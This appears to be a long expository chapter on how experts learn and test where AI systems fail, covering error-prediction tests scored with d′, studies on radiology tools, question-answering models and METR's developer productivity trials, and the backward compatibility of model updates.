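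Labels may help people generalize from single failures. Some participants labeled problems by type, such as "battlefield counting issues" or "bad prediction". Others only grouped or numbered them, with labels such as "problem2", and one wrote "bored". A person who writes a label like "battlefield counting issues" has begun to identify a failure pattern and knows what to check next time.

Participants whose labels referred to the agent's reasoning, to counting or arithmetic, or to features of the game tended to have higher total scores, with moderate correlations between 0.46 and 0.54. Other kinds of label had small negative correlations. These results don't show that labeling caused the success, because someone who already understands a fault can easily give it a meaningful name, while someone who is lost may write "problem2". The comparison group could not label anything, so comparing the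 two groups doesn't help separate cause from effect.

A meaningful label can still be wrong or too broad, like many of the rules that crowd workers wrote about a question-answering system. No one can tell from the label "counting issues" whether the agent miscounts all troops or only marines, or whether it does so in every round. To find out, the person would have to look at more decisions, including some where the agent counted correctly.

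### Past faults and future errors

A person can find faults in a past decision without being able to predict the next one. In the experiment, participants could see the agent's forecasts and check them against the rules of the game. A doctor deciding whether to trust a program's next recommendation may have no such forecasts to check.

Khanna and colleagues did not report how accurate the participants' predictions were, so the experiment doesn't show whether AAR/AI improved them. Even accurate predictions would have shown only that participants knew what the agent would buy, not that they could tell whether the purchase would be a mistake.

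*From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* describes an earlier experiment by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, from the same research group, that did score predictions but did not use AAR/AI. In it, 124 people watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simpler game. They predicted each decision, then saw what the agent did and, in three of the four groups, an explanation. People who received the fullest explanation later wrote better descriptions of how the agent worked than people who received none. But success at prediction varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions, even though people saw the result after each prediction.

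Researchers could test whether a debrief teaches people where a system fails by having two groups review the same past cases, with only one group using a debrief. Both groups would then predict whether the system will be right or wrong on new cases. The participants should include professionals, since the AAR/AI studies relied on students and people who play games.

Radiology would be a good place to start, because the 2026 review of radiology education already recommended that residents keep a log of disagreements between AI systems and expert readers. Residents could also record in it what they had expected the system to find before they saw its answer, and what kind of scan they now expect it to get wrong. Biopsies and later scans would show whether they were right.

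## Testing a mental model by asking for predictions of errors

A radiologist may finish a course or a debrief convinced that a program misses nodules beside blood vessels. The most direct way to check such a belief is an error prediction test, in which the radiologist looks at new scans and says which ones the program will get wrong.

The test has four steps:

1. A tester collects cases that the expert has not seen, with known answers, and runs the system on them.
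2. The expert looks at each case without the system's output and predicts whether the system will be right or wrong.
3. The expert rates their confidence in each prediction and, ideally, gives a reason.
4. After the last case, the tester compares the predictions with what the system did.

The expert should make predictions before seeing the system's output. Anyone who can read a scan will notice that a program has overlooked an obvious nodule, even if they know nothing about the program. This kind of checking is useful, and the best *Stall Catchers* players were good at it, but it doesn't require predicting the program's errors. The tester should also hold back the results until the end, because each result would teach the expert something about the system.

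Hiding the program's output may keep experts from using knowledge that depends on it, for example that "no nodule" results are less reliable than "nodule" results. The tester can allow for this by asking, for each scan, whether the program would be right if it reported a nodule and whether it would be right if it reported none.

### Scoring the predictions

Suppose the test has 100 cases and the system is wrong on 10 of them. Someone who predicts "right" every time scores 90 percent without finding a single error. An expert who flags 20 cases as likely errors, and catches 8 of the 10, gets this result:

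| | System wrong | System right |
|---|---|---|
| Expert predicts "wrong" | 8 | 12 |
| Expert predicts "right" | 2 | 78 |

The expert's accuracy is (8 + 78)/100, or 86 percent, which is lower than that of someone who knows nothing about the system. Other measures distinguish the two.

The hit rate is the share of the system's errors that the expert predicted, here 8/10 = 0.80. The false-alarm rate is the share of the system's correct answers that the expert flagged as errors (12/90 = 0.13). Precision is the share of flags that were errors (8/20 = 0.40). An expert who always predicts that the system will be right has a hit rate of 0.

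A high hit rate alone proves little, since a person can get a hit rate of 1 by flagging everything. Psychologists therefore combine the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.84 − (−1.11) = 1.95.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. The measure d′ is based on the idea that each case arouses some degree of suspicion in the expert, who flags the case if the suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows bell curves of the same width for errors and for correct answers, d′ is the distance between their centers, in standard deviations. A person who flags 20 cases at random will catch 2 of the 10 errors on average. Both rates are then 0.20, and d′ is 0.

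Experts can know a system equally well but differ in how readily they flag a case. All three in the table have a d′ of 1.95.

| How readily the expert flags | Errors caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 90 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly | 6.2 | 4.5 | 92% |
| As in the example | 8 | 12 | 86% |
| Readily | 9.2 | 27 | 72% |

Scoring by accuracy favors the expert who seldom flags anything. A hospital might prefer the expert with 27 false alarms, because a second look at a scan does much less harm than a missed cancer.

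Confidence ratings let the tester work out all of these trade-offs from one test, by first counting only confident flags and then adding less confident ones. The tester can also use the ratings to estimate the chance that the expert was more suspicious of a randomly chosen error than of a randomly chosen correct answer. With a d′ of 1.95, that chance is about 92 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Finally, the tester can check whether the expert's confidence is justified. If it is, about 70 percent of the cases that the expert calls 70 percent likely to be errors should be errors.

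Ten errors are too few to estimate a hit rate well. An expert who catches 8 of 10 might have a true hit rate anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent. Catching 40 of 50 would narrow that range to about 67 to 89 percent. The tester can add errors to the test without distorting the hit rate or the false-alarm rate, because each is calculated from only one kind of case. However, adding errors raises precision, the share of the expert's flags that are right. If half the test cases were errors, the same expert's flags would be right 86 percent of the time, which would badly overstate how often they are right in daily work. The tester should also tell the expert roughly how many errors to expect, or the expert may flag too few.

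### Interviews, diagrams and other measures

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists about a dozen other ways to study a mental model, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. The table shows some of them.

| Method | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Describes their reasoning while doing a task | Produces a lot of material that takes long to analyze |
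| Structured interview | Answers prepared questions about the system | Depends heavily on the interviewer's skill |
| Diagram | Draws the parts of the system and how they are related | Takes time |
| Choosing an explanation | Picks the description closest to their own beliefs | People overestimate how well they understand complex systems |
| Glitch detection | Finds the mistakes in a faulty explanation | Someone has to build in the mistakes |
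| Prediction | Says what the system will do on test cases | Needs a good reason for the choice of cases |

Hoffman and colleagues call prediction a "quick window" into a mental model, and recommend also asking for a confidence rating and a written reason. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) followed this advice in an experiment on a program that sorted items into forged and authentic. Participants saw eight examples, predicted the program's verdict on each, rated their confidence on a seven-point scale and justified their answer. With only eight examples, a person who guesses will get six or more right about 14 percent of the time.

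The written reasons are valuable because a score doesn't show what a person has misunderstood. *How to Answer Why* (2020) gives the example of a medical program that uses the time of day, because meals affect blood sugar. A user who doesn't know this will make wrong predictions, but the number of mistakes won't show why.

An interview can also bring up failures that the test cases don't cover. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking people whether they can imagine situations in which the system would give wrong answers. A pathologist might say that the system will make mistakes on crushed tissue, and the tester could then add some crushed samples. But people can easily list plausible weaknesses that the system doesn't have, so the interview works best as a source of hypotheses for the prediction test.

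In most of these experiments, people predict the system's output rather than its errors. They can use those predictions to locate errors only if they also know the right answers. The nurse who could predict the readmission program's flags did not know the right answers.

### When a system only feels predictable

The easiest measure is a questionnaire that asks people how well they can predict the system. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed one with six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They then checked whether people who agreed with the statements could actually predict the system.

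They recruited 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them a program that judged whether a restaurant review was positive or negative. Each worker saw 20 invented reviews and the program's verdicts, half of which were wrong. For instance, the program had trouble with negations and called "Wasn't good..." positive. Workers then predicted its verdicts on new sentences and filled in the questionnaire.

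The average rating was 5.4 out of 7, so most workers felt they could predict the program fairly well. But their ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with how well they actually predicted it. With 200 people, the true correlation is very unlikely to be more than about 0.2.

Workers who got a version of the program with random variation in its judgments made significantly worse predictions but rated it just as predictable. Other workers saw which words had influenced each judgment, either as colored highlights or as a bar chart. The highlights made the program feel more predictable than the bar charts did, although both contained the same information and neither improved predictions.

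In a statistical model that also included trust, time spent and other factors, workers who found the program more predictable predicted it somewhat better, while those who trusted it more predicted it worse. The questionnaire may therefore reveal something about a person's mental model, but a hospital could not use it to decide which doctors understand a program.

Schuff and colleagues suggest that the workers may have confused knowing whether a review was positive, which they could tell by reading it, with knowing what the program would say. In an earlier study by the same researchers, which used an invented task of classifying shapes, people had no opinions of their own, and their ratings did reflect how predictable the system was. A radiologist reading a chest scan is much more like the workers with the restaurant reviews, because the radiologist also forms an opinion of the case.

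### Predicting the failures of a system called Vicki

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, compared people's predictions of a model's errors with their predictions of its output. The model, which they named Vicki, was a 2016 neural network that answered questions about photographs. One of its quirks was that, when asked about the color of a small object, it might name the main color in the picture, even if the object wasn't in it.

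The 280 participants were again Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker got one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", and 100 photographs. Some predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. For the first 50 photographs, some workers learned after each prediction whether it was right. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

| | Predicting whether Vicki is right | Predicting Vicki's exact answer |
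|---|---|---|
| A simple fixed strategy | 58% (always say "right") | 31% (give Vicki's usual answer to that question) |
| Workers without feedback | 63% | 21% |
| Workers with feedback | 76% | 51% |

People learned a good deal about Vicki's errors from 50 examples with feedback, and even more about its answers. For the question "Is it raining?", workers learned that Vicki usually answered "no" whatever the photograph showed. For "How many people are there?", they learned that it was bad at counting and based its answers on the general layout of the scene.

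Some workers saw which parts of the photograph and which words of the question had influenced Vicki, or how confident it was in its top five answers. These explanations did not improve their predictions, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they noticed that it was easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

These workers learned under very favorable conditions. Vicki was wrong about 42 percent of the time, so they saw about 20 errors in 50 photographs, all concerning the same question. A doctor using a program that is wrong 5 percent of the time would see two or three errors in 50 cases, probably of different kinds. The scores also measure only overall accuracy, which works reasonably well when errors and correct answers are almost equally common but doesn't show whether feedback helped workers catch more errors or raise fewer false alarms.

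### Separating ability from difficulty

A radiologist may expect a program to fail on a scan because they think the program is weak or because they think the scan is hard. Their prediction that it will be wrong doesn't show which of these they believe. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) separated the two beliefs with item response theory, which testing companies use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time.

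In the standard version, the number of questions that person i answers correctly in set j depends on the difference

θ = aᵢ − dⱼ,

where aᵢ is the person's ability and dⱼ is the difficulty of the set. A strong student can do well on a hard set, and a weak student can do equally well on an easy one. Kelly and colleagues applied the same formula to beliefs. Here a is how able someone thinks the AI system is, and d is how difficult they think the set is for it. The researchers estimated both from many predictions by many people.

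In January 2023, researchers had 203 Mechanical Turk workers each answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and the score of either an AI system or another person. Two-thirds of the workers then saw the real scores. The AI systems were language models that the researchers chose to match the people's accuracy on each topic.

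Workers who never saw the real scores thought the AI would beat them by 3 questions out of 12, and that another person would beat them by 0.8. Feedback reduced this difference, but after 16 sets workers still rated an accurate AI system about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

Kelly and colleagues also tested whether people think of a system as having one general ability or a separate ability for each topic. The version of the formula with separate abilities better predicted people's later estimates, so people noticed that the AI was stronger on some topics than on others. But they expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the AI's and people's real scores varied about equally. By the last round, their estimates for the four topics were still too close to the AI's overall average.

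People who expect a system's errors to be spread evenly are mistaken about the error boundary, and they will trust the system too much where it is weak and too little where it is strong. The experiment could show this mistake only by topic, because workers predicted scores on whole sets of questions and not on single questions. Kelly and colleagues recommend repeating the work with experts who use an AI system regularly.

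### Does teaching improve the predictions?

In an earlier experiment, lessons about where GPT-3.5 fails did not help people answer more exam questions correctly with its assistance. Stringham and colleagues suspected that the lessons had worked but that accuracy with the model was the wrong way to measure their effect. They repeated the experiment with the same lessons but asked people when they would use the model.

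Twenty people read 20 multiple-choice questions and recorded whether they would use the AI for each one, would not use it, or were uncertain, and explained why. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people got better at recognizing when the model would fail. The average improvement was large (d = 0.88 standard deviations) and very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009).

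The lessons did not help on every subject. The table shows how often people judged the model correctly on some of them.

| Subject | Before the lessons | After the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Questions that matched none of the lessons | 0% | 63% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

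Stringham and colleagues found that in the subjects where people got worse, those people had applied descriptions that did not clearly fit the question. A person may learn a rule correctly and still misjudge which cases it covers.

The second row of the table is puzzling because people improved on these questions more than on almost anything else, even though the lessons didn't cover them. They may have inferred that a question was safe if no warning applied to it. They may also have chosen "uncertain" less often, which would raise their scores if it counted as a wrong answer, just as the Dutch radiologists could gain points on their questionnaire by guessing.

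People might have improved some answers just by reading the same 20 questions twice. An untaught group would have helped to test this, but everyone in the study had the lessons. New questions in the second round would have shown whether people could apply the lessons to cases they hadn't already thought about.

The participants were also unusual. The researchers first tried workers from Prolific, but in a pilot with six, some gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. They then recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends, partly because the study's purpose was easier to explain to them. People who know the researchers and what they hope to find may try harder the second time. But those without graduate training in computer science improved more (by 20 points, compared with 11), so the result doesn't depend on technical knowledge.

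### Why better predictions may not raise team accuracy

The example of the expert who flagged 20 of 100 cases shows why the two measures differ. Suppose this expert accepts the system's answer on the 80 unflagged cases, where it is right 78 times, and decides the 20 flagged cases alone. The system would have been right on 12 of those 20, so the team does better than the system alone only if the expert gets more than 12 of them right.

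| Expert's own accuracy on flagged cases | Correct, of 20 | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 10.6 | 88.6% |
| 60% | 12 | 90% |
| 90% | 18 | 96% |

The system alone scores 90 percent, and the same predictions can put team accuracy six points above that or slightly below it. The first row matches the people who answered exam questions alone, who may have had good reason to use GPT-3.5 even when they expected it to be wrong.

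Team accuracy can also improve when nobody's mental model has. Practice cases may make people better at the task, or people may check the system's answers more carefully because they know someone is watching. A hospital will care most about team accuracy, since that is what affects patients. But if team accuracy doesn't improve after training, the hospital needs an error prediction test to find out whether the doctors failed to learn where the program errs, or learned this but had no better answer of their own.

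### When understanding and prediction come apart

Hoffman and colleagues advise researchers to use more than one measure, because a person may do well on one and badly on another. They cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior better, and another in which people ran a simulated factory well despite a limited and partly wrong understanding of it.

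Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*. Sixty-nine people with no background in AI, most of them students, watched two AI players compete at a version of tic-tac-toe where the goal was to get four in a row on a board of 36 squares. Before each move by the blue player, participants predicted which square it would choose. Afterwards, they described any flaws in its reasoning, and later wrote about how it behaved.

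Half the participants used the original display, which charted how the blue player rated each square. The other half used a redesigned display, which also gave exact ratings and listed the five squares the player had rated highest on its last move. The researchers scored participants' written answers by the ideas they contained. For example, participants earned 15 points for correctly saying that the player ignores its opponent's moves and lost 15 for wrongly saying that it learns as it plays.

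The group with the new display averaged 129 on these ideas, compared with 109 for the group with the old display. But its predictions were no better and may have been slightly worse (p = 0.09). The list of top squares seems to have misled people, because it described the previous move. At one point, the red player's reply had changed the game so much that the best square was no longer on the list. Twenty of the 34 people with the old display predicted the right square, compared with 8 of the 35 who had the list.

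The improvement in understanding is uncertain. The researchers tested only for a difference in favor of the new display and got p = 0.049. A test for a difference in either direction would have given about 0.10. People also earned points each time they mentioned a correct idea, so those who wrote more could score higher without understanding more. Still, the overall pattern is not contradictory, because a person can know that the blue player picks the square it rates highest without knowing which square that will be.

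### Do people with a better mental model act differently?

Knowing how a system works might at least make people more careful with it. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested this with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing tools. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with an assistant that offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers set the assistant to include a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

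Beforehand, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, for instance that a language model produces a list of suggestions and the program filters them. The second group did better on questions about how the assistant worked.

The people who watched the longer video made more errors for the length of their letters and accepted more of the faulty suggestions, although Rismani and colleagues had expected them to write better letters. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, how many they accepted overall or how much they edited them. The researchers suggest that the longer video may have made people trust the assistant too much.

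The result may have other explanations. Only 42 percent of the group with the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67 percent of the other group, and this could affect how many grammar mistakes people leave in a letter. The researchers found no sign that it did, but 48 people are too few to rule it out. The analysis of faulty suggestions was also exploratory. In a pilot with eight people, the result went the other way. Faulty suggestions made up 11 percent of those accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked, and 22 percent of those accepted by the rest.

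The longer video did not teach anyone where the assistant would fail. The researchers had planted the mistakes at random, so knowing about language models and filters could not help people find them. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that explaining how a system works will make people check it properly. It does not show whether people who can predict a system's errors will act on that knowledge. The crowd workers who wrote accurate rules about a question-answering system often did not apply them, even with the rules in front of them.

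Researchers could test whether experts act on their predictions by giving them an error prediction test and then watching them use the system on similar cases. An expert who predicts an error but accepts the output anyway needs a different remedy from one who did not predict it, because the first may be short of time or have no better answer.

### What an expert can predict without knowing the system

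An expert who knows nothing about an AI system can still predict some of its errors by judging which cases are difficult, because cases that are hard for people are often hard for AI systems too. This weakness of error prediction tests matters more with experts than with crowd workers.

*SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, and asked human experts how difficult and how feasible each prediction task was. The models were more accurate on the tasks the experts considered easier and more feasible. The experts rated the tasks, not the models, but someone could have used their ratings to predict where the models would fail.

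Few researchers seem to have tested whether working professionals can predict, case by case, where an AI system will fail. Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022) came close in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*. They gave ten mock exams, each with 30 X-rays, to 26 radiologists who had recently passed the real exam, and ran a commercial AI tool on the same X-rays. After each exam, the radiologists rated on a ten-point scale how well they thought an AI tool would have done.

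These ratings covered whole exams, so they can't show whether a radiologist knew which X-rays the tool would misread. The radiologists were probably also guessing about AI in general, since the tool was not yet in clinical use in the UK, where the study took place. But the results for single X-rays show how well a radiologist could predict the tool's errors by judging difficulty alone.

| | AI tool right | AI tool wrong |
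|---|---|---|
| 148 X-rays that over 90% of radiologists got right | 134 | 14 |
| 20 X-rays that most radiologists got wrong | 10 | 10 |

On a test made up of these 168 X-rays, a radiologist who has never heard of the tool could flag the 20 hard ones and nothing else. This would catch 10 of the 24 errors, a hit rate of 0.42, with 10 false alarms among the 144 correct answers, a rate of 0.07. The resulting d′ of about 1.3 would look like real knowledge of the tool. The calculation is generous, because it leaves out the 132 X-rays of medium difficulty and assumes that the radiologist can tell which ones colleagues get wrong. Even so, much of an expert's score could come from skill at radiology.

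The tester can prevent this by choosing equal numbers of each kind of case. The study contains enough X-rays for ten easy ones the tool got right, ten easy ones it got wrong, ten hard ones it got right, and ten hard ones it got wrong. On those 40, a radiologist who flags all the hard ones will catch 10 of 20 errors and raise 10 false alarms among 20 correct answers. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 0.5, so d′ is 0. To score higher, the radiologist would have to know, for example, which easy fractures the tool tends to miss.

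Some of that knowledge could still come from reading about AI in general, so a second group of equally skilled radiologists who have never used the tool could take the same test. If the tool's users predict its errors better than this group, the difference is a fair estimate of what they have learned about it.

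## Keeping a mental model accurate in daily work

An expert who does well on an error prediction test knows, at the time of the test, where the system fails, but that knowledge may not stay accurate. Daily work may hide the system's errors, so the expert gets no chance to correct false beliefs about it. The developer may also change the system in ways that make the expert's knowledge out of date.

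### Errors that daily work hides

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand and 10 AI experts, most of them at universities, for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The radiologists had all used AI on chest X-rays every day for four years, and each read about 31 a day. Several said they had learned what their tool often got wrong and now checked those findings more carefully. They were annoyed by recurring false alarms, such as those for nipple shadows and heart monitor wires, and wanted an easy way to report them.

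Radiologists easily learn that a tool flags nipple shadows by mistake, because they recognize the shadows at once. They have much more trouble learning about cancers that both they and the tool miss, because the agreement makes the reading look correct.

Suppose a radiologist and a tool each give a yes-or-no answer on 1,000 X-rays. Each is wrong on 50, including 20 that both get wrong. They disagree on 60, and each is right on half of those. A radiologist who never learns the correct answers and always trusts their own will count 60 errors by the tool. The tool actually made 50, so the radiologist's estimate of its error rate is close. But 30 of the 60 supposed errors were correct answers, and the count leaves out the 20 errors they shared.

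The Thai radiologists said they read the X-ray first, then look at the tool's findings, and go back to the image when those findings differ from their own. This habit should help. A second look will settle some disagreements, particularly when the tool has marked a specific spot. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Lebovitz and others, which found that professionals make better use of AI predictions when they can relate them to evidence they can interpret. But when the tool wrongly reports nothing, the radiologist has no marked spot to check, and would have to hear later how the patient fared to discover the error.

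### What colleagues can tell each other

One of the radiologists told Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, "We know which findings it's good or weak at." The "we" suggests that colleagues in a department share this knowledge, although most of the radiologists talked about learning from their own use.

Sharing reports of errors should help most when the errors are rare. If a tool makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 X-rays, a radiologist who reads 31 a day will see it about once every 32 working days, and may not connect one example with the next. Ten radiologists who share their reports will together see one about every three days. New staff could learn from the same reports. One radiologist said that recent graduates were more likely to trust the tool without question, and an AI expert wanted doctors who had not helped develop the tool to have a manual listing the findings that require caution.

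In the interviews, radiologists wanted to report an error in a click or two, while AI experts hoped to learn what type of error it was, where it occurred and why. One expert pointed out that adding one click to a task doctors do 100 times adds 100 clicks. A simple solution is to require the click and make the comment optional. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong propose something similar, but they did not test it.

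Colleagues can also pass on mistakes. If the department's list comes from disagreements that nobody checked, half of it may be wrong, as in the example of the 60 supposed errors. A newcomer is even less likely to notice this than the list's author. The list therefore needs to record how each error was confirmed.

### Learning from the tool or losing practice

Experts need their own skill to notice a tool's errors. If they lose that skill by relying on the tool, as Bainbridge's argument about automation implies they would, they also lose their main source of feedback about the tool.

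He and colleagues studied the opposite possibility, that people learn from an AI system while using it. Their participants were 576 medical trainees at a teaching hospital in China, all novices at reading scans. In the first experiment, 336 of them attended a lecture on lung cancer and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then judged whether the nodules in 30 CT scans were benign or malignant. Some had help from an AI system in the workshop, some while judging the scans, some both times and some never. The system marked the nodule, listed its features and estimated the chance of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

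| AI help in the workshop | AI help while judging scans | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

Trainees who had AI help only in the workshop did about 3 points better on their own than those who never had it. The effect was larger in the second experiment, which had 240 trainees. One group had AI help for the first 15 scans but not for the last 15. On those last 15, the group was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 77.8 percent for trainees who worked alone throughout.

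These trainees evidently learned something about lung nodules, but it is less clear that they learned where the system fails. In the first experiment, trainees who had seen the system in the workshop later accepted more of its correct answers, but they rejected its wrong answers no more often than trainees who were new to it (66 and 67 percent of the time). He and colleagues report an improvement when they count the system as predicting cancer only if its estimate is at least 95 percent. But under that rule, a displayed 80 percent chance of cancer counts as a prediction of "benign", and a trainee is unlikely to read it that way.

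Trainees who had AI help only while judging scans were more accurate overall and raised fewer false alarms, but they caught about 71 percent of the cancers, compared with 79 percent for trainees without any help.

A second opinion may also be less useful when both doctors learned from the same system and the same examples, because they may make the same errors. He and colleagues calculated how often groups of three trainees would be right if they decided by majority vote. Groups whose members had AI help only in the workshop would be right 73.3 percent of the time, 6.4 points less than if their errors were unrelated. For trainees who never had AI help, the shortfall was 5.1 points, so the difference is small.

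Other studies that He and colleagues review found that using AI harmed learning. School students who had used GPT for complete solutions to mathematics problems did worse once they no longer had it. Programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar software library understood it less well afterwards and were worse at finding bugs, especially if they had let the AI write the code. He and colleagues suggest that the trainees avoided this because they could still see the scan and had to make their own diagnosis. The best performers also won a cash prize.

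The experiments were short, and the trainees had little skill to lose. A radiologist with 20 years' experience might get out of practice over several years of using a tool, and experiments like these could not detect that. Still, the results suggest it is safer to keep judging the scan oneself, as the Thai radiologists said they did.

### Sixteen programmers and a stopwatch

Experienced programmers can misjudge an AI tool even when they use it on work they know intimately and can test the code it writes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 trial that showed this, run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, that took about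 two hours each, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
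| Measured | 119 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 minutes |

AI made the developers 19 percent slower, but afterward they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Weeks of use had barely changed their minds. Experts in economics and machine learning, who only read about the study, were even more optimistic, forecasting that AI would reduce the time taken by 39 and 38 percent respectively.

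This is probably because a developer does each task only once. Someone who finishes a task with AI in two hours never sees how long it would have taken without AI, and has to guess. The doctor with the readmission program has the same problem when judging the extra care. The trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning many tasks to be done with or without AI and comparing the two groups.

The result came from tools that are now outdated. Even at the time, METR suspected that "AI slows down developers" might not hold more generally. In a post about how it communicates its findings, METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson.

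### Faster, but by how much?

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones. The table below compares the results, which METR (2026) published in February.

| | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
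| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these figures show. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

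This reluctance also limits what developers can learn for themselves. A developer who does everything with AI soon has only old memories of working without it for comparison.

Developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the second experiment in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial one, compared with 6 percent overall. So people can be badly wrong about how much a tool helps on average and still be partly right about which tasks to give it. For deciding when to use a tool, knowing which tasks it helps with is more useful than knowing its average effect.

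Later figures that rely on people's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR (2026) also used a language model to estimate how long seven of its staff would have taken to do their work without AI. The resulting time savings were about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR regards as an upper limit on the real benefit.

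A tool can also create work for people other than its user. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers. Individual developers' gains had persisted, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. The data can't prove that AI was the cause, but they show how a developer could honestly report working faster while a colleague spends more time reviewing the result.

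### When a better system leads to worse decisions

The developers' tools changed between METR's two experiments. An update can suddenly make a user's mental model wrong, even if the new version is better.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the readmission program. The program is correct for 95 percent of patients, and after a year the doctor has learned that it can be trusted on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is correct 98 percent of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors and keeps trusting the program on those patients.

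Bansal and colleagues give only the two accuracy figures, so this example uses invented numbers to show how decisions can get worse. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, 300 of them elderly. The old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, and the doctor checks those patients carefully and catches 40 of the errors. The new version makes only 20 errors, but they are all on elderly patients, whom the doctor doesn't check, so the number of uncaught errors rises from 10 to 20.

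| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on younger patients | 50 | 0 |
| Errors on elderly patients | 0 | 20 |
| Errors the doctor catches | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong final decisions | 10 | 20 |

After the update, the program makes fewer than half as many errors, but the doctor makes twice as many wrong decisions. This happens only because the doctor was good at catching the old errors, so updates are most dangerous for the users who understood the old version best. A doctor who had caught fewer than 30 of the 50 old errors would make fewer wrong decisions after the update, even without learning anything new.

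### Measuring compatibility

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. By analogy, Bansal and colleagues call an AI update compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user trusted the old one and the old one was right. Developers rarely know what each user trusts, so the paper also defines a score that ignores users:

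compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

The score is 1 if the update introduces no new errors. The paper says it is 0 if all the errors are new, but the formula gives 0 only if the new version fails on everything the old one got right.

In the readmission example, the old version is right about 950 patients and the new version is wrong about 20 of them, so the score is 930/950, or 0.98. The score is this high even though the update doubled the number of wrong decisions. Because the new version makes only 20 errors in total, its score could not have been lower. A high score therefore gives little reassurance when a system is accurate. Calculating the score separately for the cases that users trust is more informative. Among elderly patients it is 280/300, or 0.93, and all 20 new errors affect patients whom the doctor no longer checks.

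Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates in their assembly-line game with crowd workers and Marvin. After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. Some workers got a compatible update, which only removed errors. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right. Workers who got the compatible update earned more than those who got no update. Workers who got the incompatible update earned less than those who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn its errors again.

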